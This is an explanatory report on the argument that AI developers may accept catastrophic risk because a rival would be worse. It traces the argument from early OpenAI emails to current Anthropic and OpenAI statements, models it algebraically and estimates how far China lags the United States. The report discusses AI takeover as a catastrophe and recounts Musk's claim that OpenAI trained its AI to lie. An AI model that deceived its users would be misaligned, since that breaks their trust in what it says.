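# The argument that AI developers may accept serious risk because someone else would be worse

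## What the argument says and where it came from

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the comparative-risk argument to defend work they consider dangerous. They concede that their own systems could cause a catastrophe, but they keep building because they expect that someone else would otherwise build the same technology, and that the world would then face a greater danger or a worse future. Most people who reason this way run or work for frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems. These developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

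Few people who use the argument spell out all its parts. Written in full, it has five premises:

1. Someone else would build it. If this developer stopped, another would build AI of similar power, and not much later.
2. The other builder would be less safe. Catastrophe is more likely if the other leads than if this developer leads.
3. A world under the other builder would be worse. Even if no catastrophe happens, the future that the other would bring about is worth less.
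4. Joining the race does not make the race more dangerous, or not by enough to cancel what the developer gains by taking part.
5. No better option exists. Nothing else the developer could do, such as pressing for a joint slowdown or doing safety research without building frontier systems, has a better expected outcome.

The conclusion is that the developer may go on building, even though its work carries a significant chance of catastrophe.

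An "expected outcome" is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a company might think its own project has a one in ten chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a one in five chance. If it feels sure that the rival will not stop, it can go ahead without contradicting itself. How sure it can be depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if this developer stopped.

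The argument may work if a rival is worse on either safety or intentions. A rival might handle its systems as carefully as anyone but want to use them to rule, or it might mean well but be careless. The argument depends more on the assumption that someone else would build the technology if the developer stopped. Otherwise, stopping would leave the world without it for now, and the developer would have to show that taking the risk is better than waiting.

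A developer can also defend its work by its benefits alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up, Dario Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The benefits argument would hold even if there were only one AI company, whereas the comparative-risk argument depends on there being a worse rival. The two arguments also have different implications for delay. If only the benefits matter, a two-year pause delays cures by two years, which is worthwhile if it improves safety enough. If a less careful rival is close behind, the same pause might permanently give that rival the lead. Developers often combine the two arguments, as Amodei does when he writes that not building would deprive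 humanity of benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### Who the someone else might be

An alternative controller is whoever would build and direct the most powerful AI if a given developer did not. Developers have had four kinds in mind, and evidence about one kind is of little use in judging the others.

The most familiar "someone else" is a rival company, which for OpenAI's founders in 2015 was Google. Another is a rival state, which for American developers usually means China. Donald Trump made a brief version of the argument in September 2026, when he said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*).

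The developer's own government can also take control. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. A company that wins the race may not get to decide how the world uses the result. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected this in July 2017. In an email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he sketched the organisation's path as a non-profit, then a for-profit company, then a "Government project (when: ??)".

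The last kind is a small group or a single person. A human takeover is one in which people use AI to seize lasting power over the world, as distinct from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize that power for themselves. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders feared that a third, Elon Musk, might end up with sole control of such powerful AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, counts a seizure of power by Anthropic or its employees among the most catastrophic outcomes. An outsider can therefore turn the argument against a developer by asking whether it would itself be the worse controller.

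### What the developers fear

In this report, "catastrophe" means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. This includes an AI takeover that left people alive but powerless, but not a dictatorship that humans ran with obedient AI, however cruel, because some humans would still be in control. The harm from such a dictatorship belongs under the premise about a worse world.

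Developers' own staff see a serious chance of such an outcome. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, added that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

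ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), drawing on the BBC, reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but feared that the technology might soon improve itself. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors faster than people can check the results.

Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement about an event without precedent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) noted that plenty of serious researchers put the chance far lower, some near zero. The figure covers only extinction, so his estimate for catastrophe as defined here should be at least as high. The figure also covers AI as a whole, whoever builds it. The comparative-risk argument needs two numbers, the danger if this developer leads and the danger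 if another does, and Hubinger gave neither.

Some critics think such warnings are a sales tactic. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, told the Daily Sabah in June 2026 that talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

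Coxon had also heard the comparative-risk argument from the inside and rejected it. According to Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he posted that Anthropic understood the risks but felt bound to race because it believed someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and wanted far greater certainty that no safer path existed, which challenges the premise that there is no better option. He also told Axios of an atmosphere of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which bears on how bad the alternatives are. Amodei answered that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Both men fear the risks, but they disagree about what a company should do about them.

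### From Google to the founders' quarrels

The argument is older than any of the companies that now rely on it. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" with a non-profit structure, and OpenAI launched that December. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman later made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others.

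In his message, Altman was almost certain that someone else would build AI. He preferred that it not be Google, but gave no reason. He did not ask whether a second competitor might speed up the first, and the only alternative he considered was trying to stop AI altogether, which he had just dismissed. A month later he suggested that a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world, so his first plan for avoiding one company's control would have given control to a very small group.

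Musk gave the missing reason in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory under Demis Hassabis, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the *OpenAI Email Archives* had already warned him that OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer.

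By September 2017 the founders were applying the same reasoning to one another. They were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the full range of mental work). They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create one, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk broke off the talks the same day.

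Brockman also set a limit that later versions of the argument often lack. In January 2018 he told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook. The phrase is a Cold War slogan meaning that life under communism is preferable to nuclear war. Applied to AI, it means that a developer should prefer losing to a rival over winning recklessly, because even if the rival's victory would be bad, catastrophe would be worse.

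### The chain of new companies

In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg Opinion column *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us* describes the company as an attempt to be more safety-conscious than OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei doesn't name a worse company. He writes that a careful developer at the frontier could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that developer. This is a claim about marginal risk, the amount one developer adds to or removes from the danger others already pose. Absolute risk, the total chance of harm from that developer's systems, could still be high.

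In 2015, Altman wanted a better organisation to build advanced AI before Google did. Amodei instead describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company attract recruits and customers and so push rivals to copy them. He says expressly that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If the Race to the Top works, joining the race makes it safer, which is a stronger claim than the premise that joining does no harm. He admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

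Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's founders complained he had predicted their failure and then "started a competitor". His reasons had changed little since 2018, when he wanted Tesla, his car company, to become a counterweight to Google. In a Fox News interview in April 2023, he accused Google's co-founder Larry Page of not taking AI safety seriously and OpenAI of training its AI to lie. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, promising to build one product and keep it clear of short-term commercial pressure. This is a milder case of the argument, because the founders named no rival and only implied a comparison with companies that sell products.

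Fear of Google's lead was one reason OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI's former leaders later founded three more companies. Each new company could cite the earlier ones as evidence that someone else would build the technology anyway. By entering the field, it then gave the next company more evidence and helped make the premise true.

### How developers put it now

In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The argument depends heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, which they do not defend there. They later add that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

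In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post on recursive self-improvement, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the extra time from a slowdown would probably be a good thing, but that everyone could be less safe if slowing down lets "the least cautious actors catch up". They expect that Anthropic would slow or pause if other frontier developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. They think a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in front. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter when the company loosened its safety policy earlier that year, saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

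OpenAI's leadership reasons in much the same way, though Altman has also set limits on that reasoning. In a September 2026 post, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Free Press Journal, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). A month later he reportedly told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to coordinate. He also favoured an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop all the others. This account comes from Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information that relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting. The two statements are compatible only if OpenAI can keep pace with its rivals without being reckless, which is the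 point in dispute.

Olson objects that under Anthropic's logic "nothing could make it stop". This is too strong as a description of the bare argument, since each of the five premises could turn out false. It is fairer as a complaint about the developers, who rarely say what evidence would change their minds. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But safe AI could be possible and still unlikely, and he names no level of risk at which the company would stop in that case.

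## When the numbers favour building

The comparative-risk argument implies a level of risk at which a developer should stop, and a little algebra is enough to find it.

Suppose for now that a developer who builds is certain to take the lead, and that its lead ends either in success, worth 1, or in catastrophe, worth 0. If r is the chance of catastrophe when this developer leads, the expected value of building is 1 − r.

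If the developer abstains, one of two things happens. With probability p, an alternative controller builds the technology anyway. It causes a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise creates a world worth v, so this branch is worth (1 − q)v. With probability 1 − p, nobody builds for now, and the world is worth u. Weighting each branch by its probability gives the expected value of abstaining:

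p(1 − q)v + (1 − p)u

Building has the better expected outcome if 1 − r is larger than this sum. Solving for r gives the condition:

r < 1 − [p(1 − q)v + (1 − p)u]

The right-hand side is the tolerable-risk threshold. Its variables p, q and v correspond to the premises that someone else would build, that they would do so less safely, and that their world would be worse. The formula works only if the other two premises hold, namely that joining the race doesn't raise the danger and that the developer has no third option.

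The value u includes the chance that somebody builds later and more safely, so it can be close to 1 if little is lost by waiting. The value v is the chance of success at which a gamble between this developer's success and catastrophe seems as good as living in the rival's world for certain. Someone who sets v at 0.5 is indifferent between tossing a coin for success or catastrophe and living under the rival. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models rivals who develop something that could kill them all, and thinks almost everyone would refuse such a coin toss, whatever the prize.

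### Which assumption does the work

The numbers below are illustrative and are nobody's estimates.

| Assumptions | Value of abstaining | Tolerable-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = 0.3, v = 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| p = 1, q = 0.3, v = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| p = 1, q = 0.3, v = −0.5 | −0.35 | above 1 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.3, v = 0.5, u = 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

If the rival is certain to build and would create an equally good world, the threshold equals q. A developer then gains by building only if it is less likely than its rival to cause a catastrophe.

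Halving v more than doubles the threshold, from 30% to 65%, although the rival is no more dangerous than before. A developer with a 60% chance of causing catastrophe, twice its rival's, could still justify building. The argument then rests on the developer's low opinion of the world its rival would create, not on the rival being less safe. Some advocates of racing set the bar about this high. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes one who makes an exception only for people who put the chance of doom "well north of 50%". If a rival is certain to build, that amounts to valuing abstention at less than half the value of building without catastrophe.

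A negative v means that the rival's success would be worse than catastrophe. If v is −0.5 and q is 0.3, the threshold is 1.35. No probability exceeds 1, so building is the better choice at any level of risk, even certain extinction. A careless rival also becomes preferable to a careful one. If q rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the value of abstaining would improve from −0.35 to −0.05, because the rival would probably cause a catastrophe instead of succeeding. Brockman's "better red than dead" outlook rules out a negative v. People who call a rival's victory the worst thing that could happen are asserting a negative v, perhaps without noticing.

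The table's last row keeps the low v of 0.5 but gives the rival only an even chance of building, which lowers the threshold from 65% to 37.5%. With these values of q, v and u, the formula simplifies to 0.10 + 0.55p, so the most risk a developer may run is 10% if nobody else would build, and it rises by 5.5 points for each ten points of confidence that someone else will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, concede that racing may be warranted if one's opponent is certain to race. They find such certainty implausible, and add that a country can influence whether its opponent races. The formula leaves out this influence because it treats p as given. They also reconstruct the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In this report's terms, that holds only if 1 − r is larger than both u and (1 − q)v.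 A developer whose own risk r exceeds 1 − u cannot claim that racing is best whatever the other side does, and needs a high enough p to justify racing.

### When the danger is the same whoever builds

Some of the danger may come from the technology, whoever builds it. If all of it does, q equals r. With p = 1, building is then the better choice whenever 1 − r is larger than (1 − r)v. The factor 1 − r cancels, leaving only the condition that v is below 1. A developer that even slightly prefers its own victory to its rival's should then build whether the risk is 10% or 90%.

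Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proves a fuller version for a race in which each of two players chooses when to deploy. A catastrophe would harm both players equally, so the size of the harm doesn't affect when they deploy. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect to lose by it. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms race once the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Building can therefore be better for a developer than abstaining even when everyone can expect to lose by it.

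The cancellation depends on a rival who is sure to go ahead. Tan assumes the race has already begun, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the moment before it starts, in which a large enough shared danger makes mutual restraint stable. The formula gives a similar result. With the illustrative values q = r, v = 0.8 and u = 0.95, there is no threshold at p = 1, but there is one of about 66% at p = 0.9 and about 21% at p = 0.5.

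### Entering without winning

Most developers can't assume they will lead if they build. Suppose, again for illustration, that a newcomer has a 25% chance of leading, and that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if it leads and 25% if a rival leads. Suppose also that a rival's success is worth 0.8 and that the rivals will certainly build.

If the newcomer stays out, the expected value is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. If it enters, it has a one in four chance of a future worth 0.85 and a three in four chance of the same 0.60. The expected value is then 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.6625, a gain of 0.0625.

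Suppose that one more competitor makes everyone hurry, and that this adds the same amount, d, to the chance of catastrophe whoever leads. The loss is 0.25d from the cases where the newcomer leads and 0.75 × 0.8d = 0.6d from the others, or 0.85d in total. This cancels the gain when d reaches 0.0625 / 0.85, or about 7.4 percentage points.

The total chance of catastrophe gives a stricter limit. It is 25% without the newcomer and 22.5% with the newcomer if entry adds no haste. Entry therefore makes catastrophe more likely if it adds more than 2.5 points to everyone's risk. Between 2.5 and 7.4 points, entry still raises the expected value, but only because the newcomer's world would be better than a rival's. At the upper end, the chance of catastrophe would be almost 30%. Amodei's claim that a careful developer can lower the overall risk would hold only if entry added less than 2.5 points.

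A weaker entrant can add less risk before the gain from entering disappears. With a 5% chance of leading and everything else the same, that happens once entry adds about 1.5 percentage points.

Under a post about racing by Simeon on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Paul guessed that developers could reasonably conclude that racing faster adds 0.03% to the risk of doom for every 1% it adds to their share of the future. In the example above, the newcomer breaks even at about 0.3 percentage points of added risk for each point of its chance of leading. That is ten times Paul's figure, so a developer who believed his figure would enter. Paul concluded that telling developers the race is suicidal won't stop them. He thought it better to persuade the public and policymakers that a 10% chance of AI takeover is unacceptable, even if taking that risk is in the developer's interest.

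### Compton's three in a million

Few people in charge of a dangerous project have said how large a chance of ending the world they would accept. The best-known exception is the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942 his colleague Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere or ocean, and Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Compton.

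The novelist Pearl Buck told the story in a 1959 magazine article. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* summarises her account, in which Compton decided the project should go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. He also said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

We can use the formula to find the value of v that this limit implies. Suppose Germany was certain to get the bomb and would not ignite the atmosphere, so that p = 1 and q = 0. The threshold is then 1 − v, and setting it at 0.000003 gives v = 0.999997. That would mean a world under the Nazis kept all but three millionths of the value of a world in which the Allies won. If Compton had set v at 0.5, he could have accepted a risk of 50%, more than 160,000 times his limit. Polborn reads the remark about slavery as meaning that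 winning the war was worth no added risk of ending the world, which makes v exactly 1, so the numerical limit allows only slightly more risk.

The assumption that a German bomb would have been harmless is hard to defend. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out that a secret German programme could have set off the same disaster, so q should equal r. If Germany was certain to build, r then cancels and the formula sets no limit on the risk unless v is 1. Compton's limit makes sense only if he thought that an American halt might leave the world with no bomb at all. If he put that chance at one half, and valued a world without the bomb as highly as an Allied victory, v is again about 0.999997.

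Nobody can be sure that Compton set such a limit. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, Bethe added that Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question. The figure is also uncertain. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, a limit nine times stricter. The remark about the Nazis is better supported, since Polborn quotes it from Compton's 1956 memoir, published three years before Buck's article.

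Bethe may have overstated how easily the scientists dismissed the danger. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, suspected him of playing down the concerns that remained in 1945. Bethe's own 1946 article called the public's concern "very well taken". Later work supports him on the physics, though. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported that the Livermore weapons laboratory had recalculated the problem with deliberately pessimistic assumptions and found ignition "completely impossible".

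### What the rule leaves out

The atmosphere either could catch fire or could not, so Compton's limit of three in a million could only have measured the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Polborn calls the idea of fixing that chance so exactly "pure fantasy", and Ord gives a reason to think it was far higher. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons and got about three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the atmospheric one, and by then they knew more about fusion. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the 1942 calculation contained a serious error, and a 1% chance of disaster if it did. The risk from that alone would be one in 10,000, about 33 times Compton's limit.

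Nobody can calculate r or q for AI even that well. A developer who is unsure of an input can in principle use its average, provided the inputs don't vary together, but the answer often depends on differences smaller than the uncertainty. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a full set of guesses for the United States and China. In a race, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if America wins and 20% if China does. If America abstains, China builds less hastily and the chance is 15%. On a scale where a joint international project is worth 1, a successful American project is worth 0.95, and a successful Chinese one is worth 0.8 after a race and 0.85 without one.

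The author ran a simulation with these inputs and found racing better than abstaining. Using only the averages, and giving America an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.7475 and abstaining 0.7225. If American restraint cut the Chinese risk from 15% to 10%, abstaining would be worth 0.765 and would be the better choice. Commenters criticised that part of the model. One said the author had assumed the conclusion by treating safety as mostly luck, and another said the model left out the possibility that both countries would prefer to go slowly.

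When several developers apply the rule separately and any of them can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for all. Ord describes this as the unilateralist's curse. Even if nine of ten developers with the same evidence put r above the threshold, the tenth would still build if its estimate fell below. One remedy is to pool the estimates and follow the median. Enrico Fermi did something similar in March 1939. He wanted to publish research on the nuclear chain reaction, but agreed to abide by the majority after Teller and Leo Szilard disagreed.

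The formula also has no term for risk aversion, the preference for a safe outcome over a gamble with the same average. Part of that preference belongs in v and u, because an extra unit of consumption usually matters less to someone who already has many. Suppose that people consume 100 units each if this developer succeeds and 10 if the rival does, and that a life on 1 unit is no better than extinction. If every unit counts equally, v is 9/99, or about 0.09, and with p = 1 and q = 0.3 the threshold is 94%. Economists use a number, θ (theta), to measure how quickly extra units lose importance. At θ = 1, where welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, v is 0.5 and the threshold is 65%. At θ = 2, v is 0.91 and the threshold is 36%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on θ, which developers who use the argument rarely mention.

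*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies this idea to extinction. With θ above 1, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and at least 10% to avoid a 1% chance. The calculation assumes that this sacrifice removes the danger and that the planner has no rival. The results suggest that a safe but modest future keeps most of the value of a rich one. Adjusting v in this way does not settle whether a developer may rely on expected value at all when other people bear the risk.

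Counting future generations changes the scale even more. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive today, and starts with a deliberately simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. The formula gives the same result with p = 0 and u = 40/1,400, so on this scale a developer could justify an enormous risk even without a rival. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Allowing for delay also changes the answer, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few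 years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work goes slowly.

The same decision looks very different if all future people count. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* describes Bostrom's older argument that humanity could eventually support far more than 10²³ lives, so even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction outweighs billions of lives saved by faster progress. A delay of some decades then does almost no harm by comparison, and u is close to 1. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reasons this way when it recommends developing AI slowly until the risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. The first essay objects that Bostrom's argument concerned the end of all intelligent life on Earth. An AI that replaced humanity would itself be intelligent, so anyone who counts that replacement as 0 must also hold that a civilisation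 of such machines would be worth nothing.

Counting future people also changes v, because a rival's rule matters far more if it lasts. If a bad regime would fall within a century or two, v is close to 1. If u is also close to 1, the threshold falls to p × q, the chance that someone else causes the catastrophe anyway. But if AI let a regime hold power permanently, v could be very low, or negative, and the threshold could rise so high that any risk would fall below it.

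## Whether someone else would build it anyway

Developers tend to treat p, the chance that someone else builds if they abstain, as 1, without saying who would stop or how long the others would then need. Somebody will probably build almost anything possible and useful within a century, so a p of 1 over that period is of little use to a developer. The premise requires a rival who would build soon, before the world could make much use of the extra time. The rivals left when a company drops out differ from those left when a country slows down, so each case needs its own p.

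### If one company stops

The leading American developers are weeks or months apart. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

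Test scores and release dates support his view. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a leading model within about three weeks, and the models scored 154, 152 and 150. In 2026, Epoch AI found that an eight-point gap between closed models and those anyone can download amounted to about four months. At that rate, the four-point gap between Google and Anthropic amounted to about two months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out 30 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the launch dates in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

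Anthropic has already tried holding back alone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei's statement that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Its rivals didn't wait, which supports a high p. But the loss wasn't permanent, since by December Anthropic again had the highest-scoring model in one widely reported comparison. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company can check the newer six-week delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Rivals have little reason to match a pause they can't verify.

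If a company shut down altogether, other developers would take on most of its staff and computing power. Some of the staff might leave the field, but most could find similar work within weeks, because the leading developers recruit from the same small pool of people. Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Developers also rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which could rent those scarce chips to a competitor.

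Customers would also have plenty of other models to choose from. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) lists the risk of losing customers to cheaper models among the pressures that keep companies from slowing down. Some customers would move to Chinese models. Seven of the ten models that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to a count by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). But closed models, which are mostly American, took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter in mid-2025, so American rivals would probably gain most of the money.

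The effect of a company's stopping depends largely on how it stops. It could stop training more capable models but keep its staff and chips working on existing products and safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the top companies should keep their computing power from being used to improve models. A company that did this alone would keep its chips from rivals and lose its customers only gradually as its models aged. Rivals would also have one fewer leader to learn from. Even so, with several developers so close together, one company's exit seems unlikely to delay the technology by more than a few months.

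For a single American company, then, p is close to 1. But its replacement would most likely be another American company, and that changes the other inputs. Suppose that if one American company left, another would take its place nine times out of ten, and a Chinese project would do so one time in ten. Suppose also that success is worth 0.95 under the American company and 0.5 under the Chinese project, and that each has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average v is then 0.905, and the tolerable-risk threshold is about 37%. If the company kept p close to 1, which is mostly due to its American rivals, but assumed that a Chinese project would always replace it, the threshold would be 65%.

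### How far behind China is

If the whole United States slowed down, the main rival would be China. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

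The most cited measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI. Since 2023, every model at the top of its index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data run to December 2025, and Epoch dates each model from its public release.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured something slightly different, how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, Raschka compares the date a model's weights came out with the earlier date when a closed model with at least the same score became available. He uses one fixed version of a benchmark index because the usual index changes too often for fair comparisons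 over time.

By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at release. By December 3, 2026, it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model appearing. It scored 337, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at release, so being American doesn't by itself put a developer near the front.

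Other estimates of the gap fall between four and ten months. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the British government's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers may train on public questions or similar material.

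Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, showed how misleading a single ranking can be. It topped a popular coding leaderboard in July 2026, and some people thought China had caught up. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

American companies keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so public release dates understate the American lead. Models also improve more in a month than they used to. If the length of software tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, as scaling01 reports, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about 30% as long.

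### Why followers slow when leaders slow

Epoch's figure of seven months is for the gap while America is moving at full speed. To find p for a slowdown, we need to know how much of China's speed comes from following America. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compared Chinese developers to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. It calls this "drafting".

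One form of drafting is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee about the largest case then known, in which Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect answers from its models over 16 million exchanges.

Besides distillation, a follower can draft by using efficiency methods the leader has already tested, buying training data and practice environments months later at a much lower price, stealing the leader's secrets, or simply learning that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on.

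ChinaTalk's main numbers come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, the institute estimates that this advantage alone should give America a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead in half, to about 6.5 months, which is close to Epoch's seven. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole cuts the lead by somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that the true lead is about two months longer than Epoch's figure because American companies hold back some models.

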